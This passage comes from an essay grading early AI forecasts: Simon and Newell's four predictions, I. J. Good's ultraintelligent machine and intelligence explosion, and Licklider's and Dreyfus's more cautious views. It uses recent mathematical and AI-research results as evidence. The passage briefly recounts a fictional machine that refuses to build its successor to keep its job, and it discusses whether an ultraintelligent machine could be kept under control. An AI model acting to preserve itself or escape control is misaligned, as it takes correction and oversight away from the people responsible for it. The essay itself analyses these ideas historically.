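The second prediction calls for an important theorem, but there is no agreed test of importance. And "discover" could mean finding a proof, finding out whether a statement is true, or formulating the statement in the first place. When the prediction came true depends on which of these we require.

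| Candidate | What the computer did | Years after the 1967 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | Checked a long list of cases in a proof that people had designed | 9 |
| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | Found the whole proof, for a problem that people had posed | 29 |
| Navier–Stokes problem, 2026 | Found out which answer was true and proved it, for a problem that people had posed | 59 |
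| A major theorem that the computer also thought of | None of these cases qualifies | Still open |

Neither the four-colour theorem nor the Robbins conjecture is a convincing example of a computer both discovering and proving something important. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions on any flat map different colours, is certainly important, but the computer did only the routine work. A program did prove the Robbins conjecture, which says that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, but few people outside logic had heard of the problem.

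The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that one of OpenAI's internal systems had proved that a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody still has to check that this statement matches the prize problem.

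According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), mathematicians led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed on 6 October that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The proof's origins were also disputed. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The origins matter as much as the logic in judging the prediction, because Simon and Newell said that the computer would make the discovery.

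On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, which outsiders have checked to different degrees:

- Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a mathematically sound theory. This is half of another Millennium problem. Five outside physicists whom OpenAI had convened said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.
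- The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, is false. OpenAI released a Lean proof, and UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* says that a group including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis would verify and explain it.
- The Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a thin needle needs in order to turn, holds in any number of dimensions. OpenAI released the model's output and left researchers to examine it.

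It would be premature to count the last two until outside experts have given a verdict.

The most thoroughly checked result came from a different company. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean code that prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), specialists certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independent programs accept the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay institute's prize has stricter rules, including a wait of at least two years after publication.

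But this is weaker evidence of *discovery* than the Navier–Stokes result, because almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also says in the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) that he chose the approach before Anthropic's model Claude "far outpaced" him. The prediction was wrong in 1967, but it has now come true except on the strictest reading, which requires the computer to think of the theorem as well.

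### Music and psychology

The music prediction is harder to test than it sounds. Newell and Simon did not say which critics, or how many, would judge the music, whether those critics would know that a computer had written it, or what would count as "considerable".

Simon considered these questions settled. He had played recordings of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians without saying what they were. Researchers at the University of Illinois had composed both pieces by computer. The musicians found the music aesthetically interesting, and in 1994 Simon asked, "So what's subjective?"

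This test is much easier than the one in the prediction, since it replaces critics with musicians and considerable value with interest. Simon had mentioned in the 1957 speech that a competent judge found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting, so by his later standard the prediction had practically come true before he made it and wasn't much of a forecast. The prediction's wording supports a pass, but it equally allows a stricter grader to demand favourable reviews from leading critics and fail it in 1967.

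The psychology prediction does contain a quantity, "most". In 1994 Simon said people could quibble about that word, but the prediction had otherwise come true within ten years. But without "most", the prediction requires only that some theories be programs, and the Logic Theorist already was one.

The prediction said "most", and by that standard it clearly failed in 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where they would have expected early converts, and found that it had still run no simulations of thinking by 1969. Its computer ran for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that even at his own university, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit stayed as close to behaviourism as they dared. Psychologists accepted the approach only after they got personal computers in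 the late 1970s.

Whether Simon's prediction eventually came true depends on what counts as a qualitative statement about computer programs. Many psychologists now describe thinking as a kind of computation. If that is enough, Simon may have been right, but if a theory has to describe how an actual program works, he probably wasn't. There is also no agreed list of psychological theories to check.

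### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon made his most quoted forecast in a different text, where he said that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, while Communications of the ACM gives 1965 and quotes it alone, as an example of overpromising.

In the original, this sentence is part of an argument about jobs. Simon thought that employers would divide work between people and machines according to comparative advantage, which depends on what each has to give up to do a task. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or dig 2 trenches, while a man can process 5 invoices or dig 1 trench:

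One trench dug by the machine costs 100 ÷ 2 = 50 invoices

One trench dug by the man costs 5 ÷ 1 = 5 invoices

The machine is better at both jobs, but if there aren't enough machines to do everything, the man should dig. (He may not earn much for it.)

Simon concluded that people would keep their greatest advantage in work that requires responding flexibly to rough surroundings. His examples were some manual work, operating machinery such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem-solving that nobody had reduced to a procedure, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. He expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that does it.

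Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it less clear that Simon was predicting anything like human-level machine intelligence. It does show that Simon didn't expect machines to take every job. But the argument from comparative advantage works even if machines are better at everything, so it doesn't weaken his claim about what machines *can* do. That claim was wrong in 1980, and also in 1985 if we count from the later date.

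The job forecast was more accurate. Twenty years later, people still drove earth-movers, repaired things in awkward places and served customers in person, and the mass unemployment that Wiener expected had not come. But Simon was partly wrong about why people would keep these kinds of work. He thought machines would be even more useful elsewhere, whereas in 1980 machines mostly couldn't do this work at all. His claim about daily work and maintenance is too vague to grade, since "somewhat" could describe almost any change.

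### "I would make them again"

Simon never accepted that the four predictions had failed. In 1994 he told Omni that all of them except chess had come true within ten years, and that he had been wrong about chess only "by a factor of four". His summary, which he may have given from memory, made the predictions easier than they had been. He had originally predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" an "important new mathematical theorem". In 1994 he said only that it would prove a significant theorem, and he didn't name one. He described the music only as being of aesthetic interest, and no longer mentioned critics.

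Four years later, in an e-mail exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons, and added, "Some people never seem to learn."

Simon also defended the predictions in a way that didn't depend on their being right. Whenever Berliner raised the chess prediction, Simon said that science needed such predictions because they galvanised researchers towards important goals. Berliner admired him, but thought the prediction had not been "a very scientific thing to do". Simon's defence also conflicts with the excuse he gave Omni, that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess which never came. If so, the prediction didn't galvanise the field enough to come true on time.

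### The grades

Simon conceded only the chess prediction, and its wording gave him little choice, since anyone could check that no computer had become world champion by 1967. He could defend the other three for the rest of his life because they depended on words such as "important", "considerable" and "most". Precise wording allowed people to prove Simon and Newell wrong, and it is a large part of why people remember them as failures, while Minsky's claim that few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm is still open to argument. A reader who wanted to learn about the future would have learned more from the chess prediction than from the vaguer ones, because it could be shown to be wrong.

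| Prediction | At the 1967 deadline | Now, ignoring the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Wrong | Right, about 30 years late |
| New theorem | Wrong | Right, between 9 and 59 years late, unless the computer must also think of the theorem |
| Music | Too vague to grade | Too vague to grade |
| Psychology | Wrong | Too vague to grade |

The grades under the five headings also take in the forecast about work.

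| Heading | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Right for chess and theorems; still open for "any work" | Computers beat every human at chess and have proved important theorems. |
| Route | Partly right | Selective search helped, but speed and later learning mattered far more than copying human rules of thumb. |
| Order | Partly right | The four predictions share one deadline. In the forecast about jobs, Simon correctly expected rough manual work to resist automation, but he gave no detailed sequence. |
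| Date | Wrong | Chess took 40 years instead of 10, and machines could not do any work a man can do by 1980 or 1985. |
| Consequences | Partly right | People kept the kinds of jobs he named, though partly because machines couldn't do them. He gave no figures for the rest. |

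## I. J. Good, 1959 to 1970: the ultraintelligent machine and the intelligence explosion

Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years computers would do four things that people could already do. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, expected much more. He thought machines would take over designing machines, and that people would then no longer need to invent anything. Between 1959 and 1970 he published four forecasts of when this would happen.

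### The argument, step by step

In December 1958 Good gave a lecture at an IBM research laboratory, and IBM printed it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He argued that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would clearly follow, he argued. Machines would handle all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work.

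Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates the idea to this lecture, but Good dated it earlier. When he repeated the claim in 1962, he cited a page of a 1951 statistical journal in a footnote.

The version people quote comes from Good (1964), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which appeared in print in 1965. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
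2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

This argument is simple and elegant but not a proof, though an account published by Gizmodo calls it "a simple and elegant proof". The first two steps are a definition and something close to a truism. The third almost follows from them, except that Good compared the machine with any one person, and no one person is likely to build it. If building it took ten thousand engineers, a machine better than each of them might still be slower than all of them together, at least until somebody could afford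 to run many copies.

The fourth step is the weakest, because it needs an assumption that Good didn't state. Improvements must not become harder to find as quickly as machines become better at finding them. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each machine is twice as good a designer as the last:

Every design is equally hard: 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = never more than 4 years in total

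Every design is twice as hard as the last: 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + … = 20 years for ten designs

Steps 1 to 3 are true in both cases, but only the first case is an explosion. In the second, machines keep improving at a steady rate.

Good had considered a related worry in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), an essay for an anthology of half-formed scientific ideas. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might have insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. If so, machine intelligence would have a ceiling, but he thought it "odds on" (more likely than not) that there was none. That opinion is reasonable but much weaker than "unquestionably".

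Good answered two other objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably get an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could improve itself gradually instead.

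Good put the proviso about docility in a subordinate clause, but it raises a difficulty. People would have to ask the machine how to control it, and they could trust the answer only if the machine were already docile. Good gave no method for making it so. In 1959 he had said that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings", and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. But Wiener had already used the monkey's paw to show how hard it is to give a machine the right aim, and he thought this was the main problem.

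### Survival, or extinction

Good opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, but he gives very little support for this in the rest of the paper. He says later that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that such machines might solve the problems "microbes and men" have created as well as those the machines themselves create. jefftk takes him to mean that people would otherwise kill themselves off. That reading is plausible, since the paper grew out of talks that began in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, but Good doesn't mention nuclear war or any other particular danger.

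He also didn't say what "early" meant, so the claim is too vague to grade. If he meant within the twentieth century, when he expected the machine, people have survived past the deadline without it, but if he meant within the next few hundred years, nobody can say yet whether he was right.

Good seems to have later abandoned it. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* that Good recalled the sentence in autobiographical notes from 1998 and suspected that "survival" should be changed to "extinction". He now thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over. This is one author's account of private notes, so it carries less weight than a published retraction. Anyone who credits Good with the 1998 warning should also count against him the opposite claim, which he published when he was making his forecasts.

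The 1964 paper contains some of Good's later doubt. He wrote that the human race might become redundant, and he asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one.

### A megakeynes

Good wanted to know how much it would be sensible to spend on building an ultraintelligent machine. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and used it as a unit of value. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million Keyneses, or a megakeynes. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a thousandth of a Keynes to build it, and thought even this might be hard to get "without first building the machine".

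Value if it works: 1,000,000 keynes

Likely budget: 0.001 keynes, or £100 million

Chance of success at which the two balance: 0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = one in a billion

On these figures, almost any attempt to build the machine would be worth funding. But Good also said that the *sign* of the machine's value was uncertain, meaning that it might do enormous harm instead of enormous good. If that is a serious possibility, the same arithmetic can justify spending a fortune to prevent the machine from being built. When the stakes are this large, the decision depends almost entirely on whether one expects the machine to help or to harm, and Good had no estimate of that.

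The remark about the budget is a forecast, though people seldom treat it as one, and it was badly wrong. At the exchange rate of the time, £100 million was $280 million, or about $3 billion in today's money. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up from $410 billion the year before. Good also mentioned that simulating a whole man might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he didn't expect anyone to raise that much. That is a little over $1 trillion today, roughly the four companies' total for those two years.

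In 1962 he had guessed that the machine itself would cost 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion. American consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since then.

| Good's guess | 1962 dollars | Today's dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $50 million | $550 million |
| Middle | $500 million | $5.5 billion |
| High | $5 billion | $55 billion |

The four companies' planned spending for 2026 alone is about 130 times Good's middle figure and 13 times his high figure. An industry can therefore spend far more than his high figure and still not have an ultraintelligent machine, so his guess looks too low. Nothing has strictly refuted it, though, because the comparison doesn't measure what one such machine would cost. The $725 billion includes data centres that serve customers and do ordinary computing, and a consumer price index is a poor way to adjust computer costs, since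 a dollar buys much more computing now than it did in 1962. Somebody may also find a cheap way to build the machine once they know how.

### Neurons connected by radio

Most of the 1964 paper is about how the machine might work. Good expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network, which would learn from experience through rewards and punishments, as a child does. This was a minority view, and it looked weaker after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Rosenblatt's results were not Good's reason for adopting it. In the 1959 lecture, Good passed on a report that Rosenblatt considered his own latest mathematics incorrect, and he listed a good name and a lot of publicity among Rosenblatt's main contributions.

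Good had two better reasons. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons (modern counts are nearer 16 billion). The cortex does many things at once, whereas the computers of the 1960s did one thing at a time, so he thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working simultaneously. He also thought that people could substitute money for ingenuity. A well-designed machine with a billion components might learn to be ultraintelligent, but so might a carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many.

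This has held up very well, at least for the systems that exist. Companies run large language models on enormous numbers of processors in parallel, and have improved them largely by making the networks bigger and training them on more data. Good also expected the network to have an ordinary computer "at its beck and call", along with a large, slower store of information. Today's chatbots similarly run programs and look things up.

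Good's engineering details were less successful. He suggested giving each artificial neuron a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, so that two neurons tuned to nearly the same frequency would be connected, and the network would learn by improving the tuning. Nobody builds neural networks like this. His learning rule also differed from back-propagation, the one that worked. Under his rule, each connection would have a few possible strengths, with a small chance of moving up a step when it had been useful and down a step when it had been idle.

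Good made one hardware forecast with a date, writing that by 1980 large computers would "surely" have reached a billion pulses per second. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and personal computers reached a billion in about 2000. A 2026 Hackaday article on the paper reports Good as saying only that such speeds "might be common", which makes him sound more cautious than he was.

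Hackaday also says that Good didn't anticipate the modern chatbot. He didn't foresee a product that millions of people talk to, but he did write that the machine would need to handle ordinary language very fluently, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He expected people to ask it to translate, and perhaps to write prose and poetry at high speed.

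### What a machine would mean by a word

Since the machine had to use language, Good spent much of the paper on meaning. He first argued that a machine would be more economical if it learned to store meanings instead of wordings. If people can express every idea in 100 different ways, a machine that stored wordings would need 100 times as much storage, and 100 × 100 = 10,000 links for every pair of ideas it associated. Good thought brains had evolved to store meanings for the same reason.

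Good thought a network with suitable settings would pick up meanings as a child does, without anyone first solving the philosophical problem of meaning. He was right, and this is one of his more important forecasts because many symbolic AI researchers spent the next decades trying to write meanings down by hand.

To explain how a network could do this, Good adapted a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb proposed that a thought corresponds to a large group of neurons, a "cell assembly", that stays active together for about half a second. Good added that smaller groups within it, "subassemblies", stay active for around ten seconds after the thought has gone and help determine the next thought. His example was a man who recites hundreds of digits of pi. One digit isn't enough to determine the next, since each digit occurs many times. But if no run of six digits repeats in the part he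 has learned, traces of the last six are enough to determine the next one, such as the 5 that follows 415926.

Good then defined the meaning of a statement by its effect on later thoughts. He compared how likely each possible next thought would be if someone had heard that the statement was true, and if they had heard that it was false. To take an invented case, suppose that a person who hears that the milk is sour has a 40 per cent chance of thinking next about throwing it away, and that this falls to 1 per cent if they hear that it isn't sour:

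log₁₀(0.40 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 1.6

The full meaning would be a list of such numbers for all possible next thoughts, in all circumstances. Denying the statement reverses every sign.

Good's idea somewhat resembles a language model, which chooses each word according to probabilities that depend on the preceding text. But he was offering a theory of the brain, and he didn't propose training a machine by having it predict the next word of everything people have written.

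His ideas about word statistics are closer to what people later built. He pointed out that "ferry" and "fare" are obviously related, even to someone who has never seen them together, because "ferry" is used like "bus" and "bus" appears with "fare". A machine could therefore find related words by looking for words that appear with the same other words. He proposed making a table of how often each word occurs in each document, taking logarithms of the counts, and adjusting the results so that every row and column adds up to zero. The main patterns in this table (its eigenvectors) would give each word and document a list of numbers, and a document would be relevant to a word if their lists were similar. He thought the amount of calculation would be "exceedingly great".

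In the late 1980s researchers developed a very similar search method, latent semantic analysis, and today's language models also represent words as lists of numbers. Good suggested the technique without forecasting that it would succeed, so it doesn't count as a correct prediction, but it does show that he knew more about the eventual route to AI than is apparent from his famous paragraph. He worried, for example, that a vocabulary of 30,000 words contains 450 million pairs, too many to list in an ordinary computer of his time. LLaMa-3.1-405B contains about 900 times that many learned numbers.

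### The ape before the professor

In 1962 Good wrote that the hardest part of building an intelligent machine would probably be giving it the underlying intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts. After that, more money would buy the intelligence of a baby, and only a little more would buy that of the baby Newton. By 1964 he was making the same argument with an ape instead of a lizard. He thought a baby's ability to become familiar with the world around it was more remarkable than anything it learns later.

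Good was right that the skills people share with animals are hard for machines. Wiener and many others had underestimated this difficulty. But Good wrongly concluded that machines would have to acquire those skills before language. Machines wrote fluent essays before they could find their way around an unfamiliar kitchen as well as an ape could.

Good's less conspicuous forecast about the order of advances was more accurate. He thought people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language "if and only if" nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because both required a deep analysis of meaning. Both arrived at about the same time, with large language models, although neural networks learned the analysis instead of linguists writing it.

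Good was wrong about the most important question of timing, which was how long useful machines would exist before the explosion. In 1959 he thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size. The world would then go from no very good machines to large numbers of superb ones in a "very short transition period". He therefore recommended more work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Millions of people have now used language models for several years without an explosion. Machines were thus plainly useful well before they were ultraintelligent, although someone could reply that a few years is still a short transition.

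### The outcome he thought less likely

In the 1962 essay, Good made a second forecast in case machine intelligence did have a ceiling. People would have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for work that needs a little intelligence and an immense memory. These machines would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but, by the standards of gifted people, most of the results would seem uninspired.

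Few sentences from the 1960s describe the chatbots of the 2020s so well. Good was describing what machines could still offer if their intelligence had a ceiling, though he thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling. Chatbots don't show that there is one, because machines might pass through this stage on the way to something better. He deserves credit for describing the stage, but not for predicting when it would begin or that progress would stop there.

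Good proposed some much worse ideas on the same page. If machines did reach a ceiling, he wrote, the main hope for an explosive development in science and the arts would be "specially bred men and women". If they didn't, he thought a single oracle under United Nations control ought to replace all the others. He added that an American and a Russian machine might meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to join together. He was partly joking, but he did call this a possible route to world government.

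### Four dates

| Published | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain, if anyone builds one within 100 years | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine and an intelligence explosion | More probable than not within the twentieth century |
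| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years |

The 1959 range works out as follows:

Earliest: 20 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13 years, or 1972

Latest: 20 × 1.5 = 30 years, or 1989

Expressing the range as a factor makes sense for a problem like this, since a project can overrun by decades but can't finish before it starts. But Good's range was much too narrow. More than 67 years have passed, so even a factor of 3 would have been too small. The forecast was wrong even on a generous reading, where "a really useful artificial brain" only means something like a chatbot, because good chatbots arrived more than thirty years after 1989.

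The 1962 date repeats the earlier forecast, since 20 years from the December 1958 lecture is the end of 1978. By 1970 the middle of Good's range was 24 years away, further off than his forecast date had been in 1959. He was right to choose a later date, but he should probably have asked why the machine still seemed no closer after eleven years.

The 1965 statement is one of the very few forecasts by a pioneer that a Brier score can say something about. "More probable than not" means a probability above 50 per cent, and the outcome was 0:

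If he meant just over 50%: (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

If he meant 70%: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

If he meant 90%: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

So his score was at least 0.25, which is no better than answering 50 per cent to everything. His forecast combined two claims, that someone would build the machine and that an explosion would follow. Both together can't be more likely than either one alone, so he must have been at least as confident about the machine. A sceptic who gave it a 10 per cent chance would have scored 0.01. But one forecast is very little evidence about anyone's judgment, and this one looks less reckless than Simon's flat statement that a computer would be chess champion. In 1959 Good had also called it "odds on" that someone would build a useful artificial brain within a hundred years, and that forecast runs until about 2059.

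### Are machines now speeding up their own design?

Nobody has built an ultraintelligent machine, so Good's claim that one would lead to an intelligence explosion is still untested. But less capable machines already help to design their successors, which makes it possible to look for early signs of such an explosion.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

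OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

A large share of the code doesn't imply an equally large increase in speed. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 40 go on writing code, and an AI makes that part ten times as fast:

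60 + (40 ÷ 10) = 64 days

The whole project goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only shorten it to 60 days, because people would still have to choose the questions, wait for the experiments and interpret the results. Anything like Good's explosion would require machines to take over those parts too.

A small independent test suggests that AI agents can't yet conduct open-ended AI research reliably. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

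If AI were already accelerating AI research a great deal, one might also expect capabilities to improve faster and faster. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose only slightly faster, at about 16 points a year. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical and reads recent results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

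This doesn't show that the help is worthless. An index has an arbitrary scale, so a steady rise in points may hide an accelerating rise in something else. Progress would also look steady if AI made researchers more productive while the remaining problems became harder, as in the second of the two sums above. The machines would then be doing more and more of the work without an intelligence explosion.

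jefftk reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027. A paper by more than 20 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame described in September 2026, is more tentative. It says some extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. These forecasts should be judged the same way as Good's when their dates arrive.

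Good was therefore right that people would use machines to design better machines, which was far from obvious in 1959. We don't yet know whether the process will lead to an intelligence explosion, as he said it unquestionably would.

### The grades

| Heading | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Still open | Nobody has built an ultraintelligent machine or shown that machine intelligence has a ceiling below that level. |
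| Route | Partly right | He expected a huge neural network that ran in parallel and learned meanings for itself. He was wrong about radio links and the learning rule. |
| Order | Partly right | Programming in ordinary language did arrive with good translation. But language came before the abilities of an ape, and useful machines came well before any explosion. |
| Date | Wrong | The ranges of 1959 and 1970 and the single date of 1962 have all passed, and the machine he thought more likely than not by 2000 did not come. |
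| Consequences | Still open | Machines now help to design their successors, but there is no clear sign of runaway progress. The claim about human survival is too vague to grade. |

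## Those who expected less: Licklider, Dreyfus, the 1972 survey and the interviews of the 1970s

In 1959 Good thought the world would pass very quickly from useless mechanical brains to superb ones. A year later the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted nearly the opposite, a long period in which computers would be extremely useful while people still did most of the thinking. Others also expected slow progress, and a few expected none.

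### A partnership of "10 or 500" years

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The two depend on each other, the tree for reproduction and the insect for food.

Licklider had some evidence that people needed a computer as a partner. In 1957 he kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. If a computer had done all of that instantly, he could have worked about 6.7 times as fast (100 ÷ 15). He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample.

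Licklider expected computers to do the routine work, such as testing models against data. People would ask the questions, judge the results and set the goals, "at least in the early years".

Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that AI wouldn't do much thinking of military significance by itself until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

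Shortest: 1960 + 5 + 10 = 1975

Using the Air Force estimate: 1960 + 5 + 15 = 1980

Longest: 1960 + 5 + 500 = 2465

The Air Force estimate was wrong, and the full range is almost as unlikely to be wrong as McCarthy's "five to 500 years". Licklider deserves credit mainly for predicting the order of events. He said that for "a fairly long interim" people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together, which describes the next six decades well. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Karpathy (2023) agreed, and thought that computers had begun to make progress on thinking itself only in the previous year or so.

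That dent is now much larger, if OpenAI is right that its "automated research intern" can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, as Licklider expected, but the machine does much more than clerical work. The partnership could be nearly over or last for centuries more and still fall within his range.

Some of his other forecasts can be graded more strictly. He expected that within 10 or 15 years there would be "thinking centers" that combined a library with a shared computer and connected to each other over a network. Shared computers and networks did exist by the early 1970s, but the library took decades longer. He also thought that people would never store all technical papers in computer memory, partly because it would cost billions of dollars. Today's language models learn from the kind of large text collection that he ruled out.

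Licklider was too optimistic about speech recognition. He reported that a useful system with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words might take five years. Karpathy says it took 62, but he means recognition good enough for casual use. Licklider had in mind clear dictation without unusual accents, an easier standard that machines met sooner, though not by 1965.

### A little left of centre

Claude Shannon told a panel in 1961 that a friend, Ed Moore, had drawn a chart of scientists who worked with computers. Moore put those who thought of a computer as a glorified slide rule on the far right, those who thought computers were already close to thinking on the far left, and Shannon "a little left of center".

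In remarks that Muehlhauser reprints, Shannon said that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it. But he said somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do, and the imitation might be very slow. He also pointed out that brains do many things at once and keep working when parts fail, whereas one wrong connection usually disrupts a computer. In 1963, about half a century before first-rate machine translation arrived, he added that it would need machines with at least a primitive notion of meaning, and that this might take some time and significant innovation.

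Shannon thought most technology forecasts were too conservative because people extrapolate in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially. He thought people also miss sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes. He correctly predicted that electronic components would become much smaller within a decade. But he repeated the Dartmouth group's mistake about computing power when he supposed that the hardware would probably be ready if researchers solved the theoretical problems in the next few years. He also expected something close to a science-fiction robot in ten or fifteen years, so he wasn't consistently cautious.

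A careful outsider could have found the cautious view at the time. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study, but that more than 40 hours would probably have brought him closer to Shannon's view.

### Alchemy

Some sceptics were wrong too. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers can't have intuition. Computers now translate well, so at least one of those claims must be wrong.

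The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much better case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. He described a recurring pattern in AI, in which a dramatic early success led to sudden and unexpected difficulties.

One of Dreyfus's examples was a program by Herbert Gelernter that proved theorems in school geometry. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. A reviewer credited the program with a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, in about AD 300.

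Translation was his clearest case. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of the work, explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems and thought they were nearly finished, but they had solved only the easy ones.

Dreyfus thought the difficulties had a common cause. People have three abilities that he believed no one could program into a digital computer:

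- Fringe consciousness, which is being aware of many things without concentrating on them.
- Telling the essential from the accidental, so that one sees what matters in a problem without trying everything.
- Ambiguity tolerance, which is coping with words and situations that could mean several things.

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) gives an example of why ambiguity is hard. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", or "because they advocated revolution". "They" means the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second. Grammar doesn't determine which, so the reader has to know something about politics. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, agreed that machines would need such knowledge to translate. He thought researchers should give it to them, while Dreyfus doubted that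 anyone could put it into a program.

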